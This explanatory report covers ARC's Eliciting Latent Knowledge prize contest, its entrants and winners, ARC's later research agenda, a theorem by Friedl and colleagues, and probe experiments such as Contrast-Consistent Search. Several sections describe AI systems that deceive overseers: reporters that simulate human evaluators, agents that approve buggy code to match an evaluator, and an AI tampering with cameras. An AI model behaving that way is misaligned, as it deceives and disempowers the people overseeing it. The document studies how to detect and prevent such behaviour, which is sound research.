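The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was looking for people as well as proposals. It wrote in its contest announcement that major purposes of the contest were to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing and to teach them ARC's research method. It thought attempting ELK in the worst case was a good way to "get into ARC's headspace", and it promised to try to answer every clarifying question, however "dumb".

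Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote that the contest existed mostly to find potential hires. ARC was then about a year old and consisted of Christiano and Xu. Karnofsky said ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. He thought a good hire probably needed a general technical background and the persistence to keep asking naive questions, but not necessarily any experience in alignment.

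He also urged people who would never work at ARC to enter. He argued that someone who recruits for alignment research, or who wants an opinion on how hard the problem is, will judge better after seeing the work up close, much as a charity evaluator learns from a site visit. This benefit would barely show in anyone's career, so evidence about who became a researcher covers only part of the contest's purpose.

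### What an entry cost

Karnofsky warned that most people would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. Several readers then reported or estimated how long the work took:

| Person | Background | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Almost no formal technical education | 20 to 30 hours | Proposals that would have won $15,000 |
| Ajeya Cotra, co-author of the 2021 report | Computer science degree; mostly writes | 20 hours (estimate) | About an even chance of $5,000 |
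| Rohin Shah | Alignment researcher | About 5 hours of reading, then 1 hour | A rough proposal with its own counterexample |
| A software engineer | 15 years' experience, none in machine learning | 8 hours of reading, about 20 planned in total | Doubted finding a new idea |
| A machine-learning engineer | About 7 years' experience | 2 hours | Two strategies, which the engineer hesitated to submit |

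Cotra estimated that it would take 10 hours to read the report and ask questions, and another 10 to turn an idea into an algorithm with a counterexample. With an even chance of success, that would mean 40 hours of work for each $5,000 prize, or $125 an hour, and more when counting the chance of a larger prize. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned him between $500 and $750 an hour if he had been eligible, though after his first 10 to 15 hours he didn't think he was clearly on track to win anything.

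Cotra and Karnofsky were both insiders who had conversations that a stranger would not have had. Cotra had spent about 100 hours on the report and had often talked with Christiano. Karnofsky had also discussed AI safety with Christiano at length, and had asked so many questions about a draft that the authors changed it to answer some of them.

The results suggest that the typical entry paid less than Cotra estimated. ARC's $274,000 came to about $1,390 for each of the 197 proposals. That is about $70 an hour if each took 20 hours, or about $46 if each took 30. These averages overstate what the typical entry earned, because 141 of the proposals (72%) earned nothing. However, nobody recorded the hours spent on all the entries, and Cotra was estimating her own chances, not an average contestant's.

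A member of ARC's staff gave a rough standard for judging people by these times. Someone with a degree in mathematics or computer science but no experience of alignment would seem a fairly good fit if they produced a decent proposal in about 30 hours, split equally between reading, resolving confusions and coming up with ideas. For someone who had already thought about alignment a good deal, the figure was two to eight hours, and many existing researchers should need less than one. The staff member added that a good proposal is evidence of talent, but many talented people might fail to produce one in that time.

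The contest could therefore help ARC notice promising people, but gave it little reason to dismiss anyone. It also depended on people being willing to submit. The machine-learning engineer in the table held back for fear of wasting ARC's time, and ARC worried about people ruling themselves out in this way. Another reader urged the engineer to send the ideas in, and ARC's staff member confirmed that ARC would like to see them.

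### Where the winners came from

Jacob Hilton, one of the first-round winners, is the clearest link between the contest and ARC's later staff. The profile *Jacob Hilton*, by the training programme ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), describes him as a researcher and the executive director at ARC. He has a doctorate in set theory and previously worked at OpenAI on scaling laws, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers.

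Hilton, the contest winner who joined ARC, was not new to AI research. He had worked on closely related problems at a leading AI company, and ARC might have recruited him without a contest. The profile gives no reason for his move, but his entries may have shown ARC that he was good at its kind of theory, or shown him that he enjoyed it.

A December 2025 copy of the Alignment Research Center's staff page lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Only Hilton is among the named winners. The list leaves out anyone who joined ARC after the contest and left before December 2025, including anyone who moved with its evaluations team when that became a separate organisation, METR. ARC also never named some winners, so they can't be checked against the list.

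The Alignment Research Center's final results and its first-round announcement together name 32 winners, leaving out Karnofsky and the anonymous contestant P. They fall into these groups:

| Position before the contest | People | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Established alignment researchers | 3 | Beth Barnes, Abram Demski, Victoria Krakovna |
| Had already contributed to the discussion of ELK | 3 | Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell, Scott Viteri |
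| Background in related work at OpenAI | 1 | Jacob Hilton |
| Unknown | 25 | Includes Sam Marks, Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Hoagy Cunningham |

Demski had already won a prize for alignment research in 2018. Barnes was recruiting newcomers herself within months of winning, as one of the mentors MATS listed for the summer of 2022. Kumar and Maxwell had proposed solutions to ELK before ARC offered any money, and a comment by Viteri had helped David Dalrymple reach one.

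At least seven of the 32 winners (22%) were therefore not new to the subject. At most 25 were newcomers, and the true number is probably lower, because some winners whose careers are unknown may have worked on alignment for years. This count includes a job in 2025 or 2026 for only one winner, Hilton, so it can't be used to calculate how many stayed in the field. Winners whose later careers are unknown did not necessarily leave it.

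By 2025, ARC was recruiting through an ordinary application form. According to its job page, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, ARC paused hiring in April 2025 and expected to resume around August. Although the contest is over, the page still refers applicants to the ELK report for ARC's high-level agenda. ARC had also told contestants that it might consider promising proposals for prizes after the deadline.

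### What entrants said about it

The most direct testimony in the contest's favour comes from one of the four people who received retroactive prizes. This person had been on the forum LessWrong for about a month and had not expected an award. They commented under the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announcement that the award "makes me want to try harder at ELK", then disputed one of ARC's counterexamples. The prize therefore motivated at least one person who was new to the forum, though not necessarily to AI research.

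An entrant who commented on the Alignment Research Center's first-round results had a more mixed experience. They had spent a lot of time in what seemed to be blind alleys and were unsure what that implied about their fitness for the field, but they had learned a few basics of modern machine learning.

The announcement drew more than a hundred comments, many of them from beginners. One said they knew little about machine learning and hadn't finished the report. Another shared a short glossary of the SmartVault example in case it helped others, and a third described a group discussion in which people got stuck on whether the robber or the AI was the real adversary. On February 18, three days after the deadline, someone posted a summary of their understanding and asked for corrections, presumably because they wanted to understand the problem even though they could no longer win a prize.

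Some contestants also got individual attention from ARC. *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK* is a revised version of Viteri's first entry, and it highlights the changes Xu had asked for by email. For someone without contacts in a small field, an exchange like this could be worth more than the prize. It also let ARC see how a contestant responded to criticism, which a finished proposal would not show.

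This shows that people learned something and worked harder for a few weeks, but it gives little idea of how many carried on. People who gave up early had less reason to comment, and those who wrote in early 2022 could not yet know whether they would make a career of this research.

### The game as a teaching exercise

Some newcomers learned of the method through the report alone. One later reviewer assessed the report's effect on himself and on the AI safety community in Berkeley, and thought most of its value came from seeing the builder-breaker method at work. He thought its examples had helped him and others understand how ARC thinks.

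MATS offered a more structured way into alignment research. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* invited applications for a second cohort that would start in June, less than four months after the ELK deadline. Applicants had to answer selection questions written by each mentor they wanted to work with. The invitation did not mention ELK entries as a qualification, but the questions were on a separate website, so a mentor could still have used ELK to choose people. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and seven mentors in the cohort, and includes ARC among the mentors' organisations.

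One of those mentors, John Wentworth, taught an exercise much like ARC's game. He calls it the "Game Tree of Alignment" in *MATS Models* (2022). Participants list strategies for aligning AI, then the ways each could fail, then repairs for the failures, then the ways the repairs could fail. If a strategy depends on an assumption about the world, they look for evidence for and against it. Once the tree becomes unmanageable, which Wentworth expects to happen quickly, they look for problems that recur on many branches.

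An unsigned document titled *Alignment Game Tree* shows what such a tree can look like, though nothing in it connects it with MATS. One branch begins with an AI that has only five minutes and limited resources for its task. The breaker answers that the AI could hand the work to another five-minute AI, which could do the same, and so on without end. The builder can then either ban successors, which requires an exact definition of a successor, or try to make the AI truly value finishing within five minutes. The breaker replies that defining such a value may be as hard as aligning the AI.

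Other branches run into a similar obstacle because the builder needs a way to tell what an AI values. A plan to inspect networks and discard those with bad goals fails if people can't interpret the goals, and a plan to cultivate human values inside an AI needs some way to check that they are there. Wentworth wants students to notice this sort of recurring problem. But many of the breaker's moves in this tree are questions of the form "how do we know?", and ARC's rules would also require a concrete case in which the plan goes wrong.

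About 15 MATS participants built their tree as one enormous nested list in a shared document. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many participants complained that they couldn't manage it. He suggested appointing people specifically to attack the proposals, and perhaps using sticky notes on a wall.

The exercise is meant to save time. Wentworth believes that most newcomers to alignment waste years on dead ends or minor problems, and that following enough branches leads people to important problems sooner. He points out that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant all arrived by different routes at ontology identification, the problem of matching a model's concepts with people's. He says Christiano got there within months of adopting the builder-breaker method, after years on approaches that Wentworth considers dead ends.

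That is weak evidence for a teaching method. All three were experienced researchers, one of them is Wentworth himself, and whether Christiano's earlier work was a dead end is a matter of opinion. Participants in Wentworth's workshops reported getting a lot from doing them once, but he did not know whether the skills would last. His training lasted only three weeks, and he thought he would need closer to a year to produce researchers with skills like his own.

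MATS also removed obstacles that a contest leaves in place. Its organisers thought many capable people stayed out of alignment because they lacked mentors, colleagues or financial security, or were not in a position to take risks. They offered scholars $22,000 for completing the whole programme, plus housing, office space and other expenses. In the ELK contest, people did the work first and most received nothing, which is hard on anyone without savings or spare time. But a contest let ARC reach far more people, because reading a proposal takes much less time than supervising its author for a summer.

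### What careers can and can't show

A complete record of the winners' careers would show roughly how often people went from the contest into alignment research, but not whether the contest was the reason. Suppose 16 of the 32 named winners work in alignment today. If 14 of them would have done so anyway, the contest brought in two people. If only four would have, it brought in twelve, but the career record would be the same.

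The first number would probably be high even if the prizes had no effect. Anyone who spent 20 hours on ARC's dense report was already interested in alignment. ARC then gave prizes to those who did best at a task resembling its own research, so winners were already more likely than other entrants to succeed in the field.

The field was also creating other ways for new researchers to join. MATS's summer cohort alone was about as large as the group of named winners. Someone who entered the ELK contest in January and joined a training programme in June could be counted as a success for both.

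A better study would compare the entrants who narrowly won a prize with those who narrowly missed one. ARC's 24 honourable mentions are a natural comparison group. ARC admitted that its judgements were fuzzy and not quite consistent, so luck would have decided some of the close cases, making the two groups more alike. But the groups are small. If 50% of the 32 winners and 30% of the 24 others were still in the field, the difference would be 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 13, and chance could easily produce a difference that large. An outsider also could not easily make the comparison, because ARC's results don't name the people who received honourable mentions.

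Even a larger study of this kind would measure only the effect of winning. Both groups had read the report, learned the game and perhaps exchanged emails with ARC, so comparing them wouldn't show what they gained from that. To measure the effect of holding the contest, someone would need to follow similar people who never heard of it, or who considered entering and didn't.

The number of entries is not a reliable measure of how many new researchers a prize brought in, because it can change quickly from one prize to the next. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *From Announcement* that the first round of their general alignment prize drew over 40 entries in two months at the end of 2017, far more than they had hoped for. They had planned to award $5,000 but divided $15,000 among six winners. The fourth round, a year later, drew only 10 entries, although it stayed open much longer.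 Some of the first entrants may have had work nearly ready when the prize was announced, and a contest can quickly attract such work without adding anyone to the field.

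## From described counterexamples to mathematical proof

In 2021 Paul Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that nobody could break with a plausible failure story. His goal in *My research methodology* was broader than ELK, because the strategy had to prevent an AI from ever deliberately deceiving people and resisting correction. He was optimistic partly because he thought people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to see clearly why they can't. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter.

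The 2021 ELK report expressed optimism about making significant progress within a year, either by getting closer to a solution or by learning what made the problem so difficult. When the contest results came out, about nine months into the work, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at about a third. By then ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick, but it had not found anything like a core obstruction.

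At the end of 2022, ARC had neither found a solution nor explained why none could exist. It had chosen one approach and divided it into three open problems, which may or may not count as significant progress. Christiano's forecast had no deadline, so it can still come true, but after five years nobody has produced such a strategy. His *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announces that he is again ARC's executive director, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This estimate isn't directly comparable with his earlier forecast, since it covers a single research programme with limited time.

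### Looking for the normal reason

The builder's strategies in the 2021 report tried to make training favour an honest reporter. The approach that ARC chose in 2022 starts from a different question, which is why the predictor forecasts that the diamond will look safe. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets it out in two steps:

1. Collect episodes without tampering, and find the normal reason why the predicted images show the diamond staying in place.
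2. When a new plan also leads to images of a safe diamond, test whether the same reason still applies.

The first step is possible in principle because the predicted images follow a specific pattern. Millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it hardly changes from one frame to the next. Something in the predictor's weights must produce this pattern. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

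Now suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames. The images are the same as before, but different atoms reflect the light, so the explanation no longer applies. It would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom by atom. The original atoms normally stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the robber made an enormous disturbance and carefully arranged for the result to look the same. After so many counterexamples about translation, the idea is attractive because nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones to notice this difference.

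A real predictor would have many reasons for expecting a safe diamond, and the training set might include a few episodes of tampering. ARC therefore sets a small threshold, ε, above the share of training episodes that tampering could account for. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the training episodes might then be the full set of good reasons. A new plan is acceptable only if every such set explains why the diamond looks safe.

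For example, suppose the developers set ε at 0.1% and the reasons divide up as follows:

| Reason the diamond looks safe | Share of training episodes | Share explained without this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 10% |
| The vault stops a thief | 9.99% | 90.01% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The other two reasons alone explain 99.99% of the episodes, so they might be the only good reasons, and a plan that relies on tampering fails the test. A plan that stops a thief passes, because no set of reasons can explain 99.9% of the episodes without including that reason.

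If the training episodes contain no thieves, stopping a thief explains 0% of them, so under this test the developers would reject a clever new defence just as they would reject tampering. That is a serious fault in a method meant for an AI that finds defences people haven't thought of. ARC sketched a repair using a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. The diamond is safe whether nobody comes or the vault stops a thief, and its safety makes both the camera and the plate look normal. A robber who tampers has to fool the camera and the plate separately. The developers could therefore look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet. ARC thought this plausible but put it aside because the details depended on the definition of an explanation, and it had no adequate one.

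### A composite number that passes for prime

Even with a definition, the approach would fail if two quite different mechanisms could be impossible to tell apart efficiently. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC raises this counterexample to its own plan and illustrates it with a test for prime numbers.

The *Fermat test* checks whether a number *n* is prime. Pick a random whole number *a* smaller than *n*, raise it to the power *n*, and divide by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Every prime passes, and almost every composite number fails after one or two tries. With *a* = 2:

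| *n* | Power | Remainder | Result | Prime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2⁷ = 128 | 2 | Pass | Yes |
| 15 | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | 8 | Fail | No |
| 561 | 2⁵⁶¹ | 2 | Pass | No (3 × 11 × 17) |

The number 561 is a *Carmichael number*, a composite that passes for every choice of *a*. It passes by coincidence, because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors, 3, 11 and 17, gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. This means 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and therefore also when divided by 561. Multiplying by 2 gives 2⁵⁶¹, which leaves the remainder of 2 needed to pass the test. For a prime, the same divisibility condition always holds, because its only prime factor is itself.

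Suppose people notice that many numbers pass the Fermat test and explain this with the concept "prime". They then ask an AI to find a prime with some further property, using the test as the definition of "prime". If that property is rare among primes and common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. In the extreme case, they ask for a number above 100 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every *a*. No prime meets these conditions, so the search can only return Carmichael numbers such as 561. In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to cameras showing smiling people, primes correspond to people who really are happy, and Carmichael numbers correspond to hacked cameras.

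The example isn't a complete counterexample, because mathematicians have efficient tests that detect Carmichael numbers. One is the *Rabin–Miller test*, which repeatedly halves the exponent. If *n* is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. Since 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, it also leaves 1, so 561 is not prime.

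ARC worries that training might find the equivalent of the Fermat test without finding the equivalent of Rabin–Miller. Rabin–Miller is the better test, but it is somewhat more complicated, and there is no obvious automatic way to get to it from the Fermat test. People knew the Fermat test long before they had a robust one, in the 1970s. A general procedure for extending such tests would have to rediscover that piece of number theory without using any facts about numbers, which ARC called "a tall order".

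ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms with no known efficient way to tell them apart. It regarded this as only weak evidence that no such pair exists, because "distinct mechanisms" had no precise definition, which made an example hard to recognise. ARC guessed there was "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of the claim that no such pair exists is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. That was still high enough to make the claim worth pursuing, but it means ARC thought its main plan would probably need something extra.

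This counterexample is more fundamental than the ones ARC used against contestants, in which an honest reporter exists but training might produce a human simulator instead. Here, no honest reporter is efficient enough for gradient descent to learn, however much the training objective would reward one. Interpretability wouldn't help either, because people can't extract a distinction that no efficient procedure can make.

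ARC accepted that this case might fall outside ELK, which only asks for what a model knows, since such a predictor arguably doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with the cameras. But it refused to treat the case as harmless, because an AI that disempowers people without knowing it has still disempowered them. It also feared that researchers could use the vague definition of "knowledge" to excuse any failure they didn't understand. It listed some fallbacks, such as making sensors harder to fool than the task is to do, or showing that an AI can't tamper by accident and that deliberate tampering is detectable. But it was reluctant to accept a situation in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could and only stronger defences stopped them.

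### From explanations to estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) spent much of 2022 trying to define what counts as an explanation. Its candidate was the *heuristic argument*, a chain of reasoning that treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. It is weaker than a proof, because a new observation can overturn it. A commenter on an earlier ARC overview described it as a way to specify which part of a system one is treating as noise.

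By 2026 this work had led to mathematical claims that people can try to prove or refute. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's own views rather than the organisation's, describes the main one, the *Matching Sampling Principle*. In its average-case form, it holds that for any type of network and any degree of precision, there is a way to analyse the weights of random networks of that type that estimates their behaviour at least as well as running them on sample inputs. ARC calls such estimates "mechanistic". The word still has no exact definition, but the central rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

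The overview illustrates the rule with the problem of estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 20, a sampling estimate treats the rest as similar and puts the average at 20/1,000, or 0.02. The mechanistic method starts from the presumption that the scores balance out and are unrelated to one another. The 1,000 scores then give no information about the others, which are still expected to add up to zero, so the estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

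The mechanistic estimate could be badly wrong if the scores are in fact related. ARC claims that some structure will then explain the relation, and that someone can point it out to correct the estimate. This is a version of the *no-coincidence principle*, the idea that a sufficiently surprising pattern always has a reason.

The same caution applies to a reporter that has answered correctly in every test. Sampling can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator if every sample is easy, but an estimate based on the weights might. ARC therefore hopes to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically, even if nobody has seen it do so, and then train the model to lower that estimate. It also plans to record structure as it forms during training, because a finished network could in principle be as unreadable as the obfuscated human simulators that defeated some contest entries.

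So far, the strongest results concern much simpler objects. ARC has an algorithm that takes the weights of a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, and estimates its average output on random inputs. Averaged over random choices of the weights, it reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. The algorithm tracks statistical properties of the activations, such as their averages and correlations, from one layer to the next. But a trained model's weights aren't random, and according to the overview, ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which structure has to be identified and used in the estimate. The overview's author would regard continued failure to understand one as "a huge red flag".

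ARC's contests reflect this change. Jacob Hilton has announced a White-Box Estimation Challenge, with prizes of at least $100,000 for better estimation algorithms for random multilayer perceptrons. In the ELK contest, contestants won by forcing ARC to think of a new counterexample, and ARC decided whether it was new. In an estimation contest, the organisers can measure each algorithm's error against the right answer, so the results depend far less on judgement.

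Mechanistic anomaly detection has not become precise in this way. The overview lists it as an optional ingredient, "mostly on the back burner", and reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. The overview's author can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano agrees that ARC has spent little time on the idea recently, and says this is because finding explanations at all will probably be the harder part. ARC has therefore formalized questions about estimation further than the step that would distinguish a real diamond from one faked by a hacked camera.

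### Whether the new agenda is on firmer ground

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who spent 15 months there, explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he had become sceptical. Some things inside a neural network are accidents of training that nobody can or should explain. One of his objections is that once ARC admits this, it is unclear where to draw the line between an accident and a regularity that needs a reason. An explanation that covers too little could leave out the mechanism that makes a model dangerous.

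*David Matolcsi's Shortform* concludes that either the research direction is fundamentally unsound or Matolcsi still misunderstood some of its basics after more than a year. Either is bad for ARC, since outsiders would struggle to check an agenda that a full-time researcher can't grasp in that time. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections. Replying to one of the posts, a researcher who had since returned to ARC wrote that ARC's answers in 2026 were clearer and easier to falsify than those of 2025, though perhaps no more comforting to Matolcsi.

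In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that gradient descent could search for explanations as it now searches for capable models. He gives this less than even odds. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will know within 6 to 12 months. The prospect of a clear failure is an improvement over the builder-breaker game, which could continue for as long as someone had another proposal.

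### A theorem about training on feedback

The clearest formal result about ELK came from outside ARC. Friedl and colleagues prove that a broad class of training strategies can't guarantee an honest model. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which extend the Bayes nets of the 2021 report by adding a node for the agent's decision and one for its score. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent can see that variable when it chooses.

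In their main example, an AI receives a weather report with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. One question is whether the sun was shining, which the report doesn't include. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI can make a good guess. But the developers have no record of whether the sun was shining, so the AI's score can't depend on it directly.

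The theorem needs three further definitions:

- An *agent* is a rule that produces a way of answering for any circumstances, including changed ones such as a hotter country or a jammed wind gauge.
- An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of circumstances if it gets the best achievable expected score in all of them.
- A *training strategy* consists of a way to score answers, a way to collect data and an algorithm that turns an initial agent into a trained one. The score can use only what the developers observe.

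The paper first shows the conditions under which rewarding true answers works. Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they err, the referee's call is honest but untrue. If the linesmen were always right and the referee understood this, the honest calls would be exactly the true ones. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this for sufficiently capable agents whose observations determine the answer. The proof builds on an earlier theorem by two of the researchers, which states that a robustly capable agent must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. The proof also assumes that the agent's answer doesn't affect anything else its score depends on.

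The developers, however, reward the agent for saying what an evaluator believes to be true. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Suppose an engineer always approves code with a certain kind of bug. An agent that reports the bug loses points, so the best-scoring agent also approves the code. This result proves the 2021 report's point about labelling errors.

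The main theorem covers the more favourable case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. It assumes that the evaluator would make a mistake somewhere outside the training circumstances, and that the training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

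The proof compares two goals. One is to give the most probable answer, and the other is to give the evaluator's answer.

1. The evaluator is always right in training, so the two goals call for the same answers there.
2. Consider an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in all circumstances. It gets the best possible score in training.
3. The strategy is indifferent between agents that do this, so it may produce this one.
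4. In the circumstances where the evaluator errs, the agent repeats the error, although it has the information to answer correctly.

The argument holds however clever the evaluator is, as long as it can still be wrong about something. Hiring better judges or giving them AI assistants only changes the circumstances in which the agent fails. The result also doesn't depend on there being a vault or a human, on any assumption about how the model works inside, or on the earlier theorem about causal models.

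Rewarding honest answers does not avoid the problem. Economists have designed auctions in which bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but these auctions work only because the winner receives the object. ELK requires a model that keeps answering honestly after training, when no reward depends on its answers.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. If a strategy might produce any agent with a perfect training score, it follows almost immediately that it might produce a bad one. Someone in the contest's discussion thread made much the same point using the example of a barrel of random programs.

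Gradient descent is surely biased toward some of these agents over others, and it may strongly favor simple ones. Friedl and colleagues allow for this by defining indifference in terms of what the developers know. A bias toward honest agents can't justify certainty if nobody has established that it exists. But if someone could show that a training method is biased toward the honest agent, the theorem would no longer apply to that method. The penalties in the 2021 report and most of the contest entries were attempts to create such a bias. ARC still bases its view that they fail on individual counterexamples, some of which it doubted itself.

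The theorem also rules out only strategies that are certain to produce an honest agent. A strategy that produced one 99 times in 100 would be consistent with the theorem, and developers might want it even though it wouldn't meet ARC's worst-case standard. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and then asks it to answer as if for an ideal one. This relies on the model generalising as intended, which may happen but isn't guaranteed.

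The theorem also doesn't cover methods that inspect a model's internals. The score in the formal model depends on variables in the environment that the developers can see, not on the agent's own computation. Two agents that give identical answers in training may compute them differently, and developers could use a method that detected the difference to select the honest one. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work use interpretability to provide feedback. Mechanistic anomaly detection would be another such method if someone could define it. ARC's primality example is a challenge to these methods, but it remains an analogy without a confirmed instance.

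The theorem also doesn't address ontology mismatch, because it assumes shared variables. A negative result doesn't strictly need that harder setting, since a strategy that can fail when everyone shares the same concepts already fails in the worst case. But the theorem doesn't show how much harder the problem becomes when the concepts differ.

Friedl and colleagues supply part of the general account of failure that Christiano had called a second kind of victory. They replace a series of stories about ever better judges with one argument, and they identify that a successful strategy needs some known reason for training to prefer honest agents over others that score equally well. They do not rule out such a reason. The account Christiano wanted would have to explain why penalties on complexity, computation and inconsistency all fail, and whether looking inside the model must fail too. The primality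 example comes closest to explaining that wider failure, but ARC has neither proved nor ruled out that the situation it describes can arise.

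## Experiments on eliciting knowledge from trained models

The impossibility theorem does not rule out methods that look inside a model, and since 2022 researchers have tried many of them on real language models. They choose questions whose answers they already know, withhold some or all of those answers from the method, and then check its results against the known answers.

Most of these methods use a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and outputs a label such as "true" or "false". A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training one amounts to finding a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones.

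### Searching for consistent answers

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed training a probe without labels, so that people wouldn't have to label cases they can't judge. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They expected few features of a model's activations besides truth to be consistent in this way.

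CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". The researchers run the model on both and record its activations. From each "Yes" text they subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts, and they treat the "No" texts in the same way, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

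*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that always answers 0.5 would satisfy it perfectly, so the second term requires at least one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. Some examples show how the terms work together:

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
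| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". For simplicity, the researchers used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, though they also described a way to choose without labels.

On ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning and the probe. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt as direct questioning.

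The test most relevant to ELK used prompts that began with a series of wrong answers, which might lead a model to continue in the same way. These prompts had little effect on most of the models. UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that the probe was finding something other than what the model was about to output, but the evidence came from a single model and a mild form of deception.

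### A loss that any feature can satisfy

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than knowledge can minimize this loss equally well. Two of them, Vikrant Varma and Rohin Shah, had already done theoretical work on ELK.

Their first theorem takes any feature *h* that is either 0 or 1 for each question. It could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The loss is then:

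[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + [min(*h*, 1 − *h*)]² = 0

The first bracket is always zero. In the second, either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero, so the minimum is zero too. The probe is perfectly consistent and confident about the number of letters, so it has the best possible loss.

A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities, using a slightly corrected, symmetrical version of the loss. Any such probe can be changed to give any other set of answers to the questions while keeping exactly the same loss. The change replaces both of the probe's probabilities with one minus their value wherever its answers differ from the other set.

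These proofs show that bad probes with a perfect loss exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may tend to find knowledge for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, using film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. In many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, the probe perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

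Nobody would expect those words in real data, so the next experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The probes predicted her opinion and failed to classify the review. A subtler version never stated her opinion about the text in question. Alice classified texts by topic correctly but deliberately gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics.

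This looks like a human simulator, with Alice as the human, but the experiments don't prove that the probes represented her beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could get the same results in the version with a stated opinion by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. Both explanations are equally damaging to CCS, because in each the probe has found something other than the model's knowledge.

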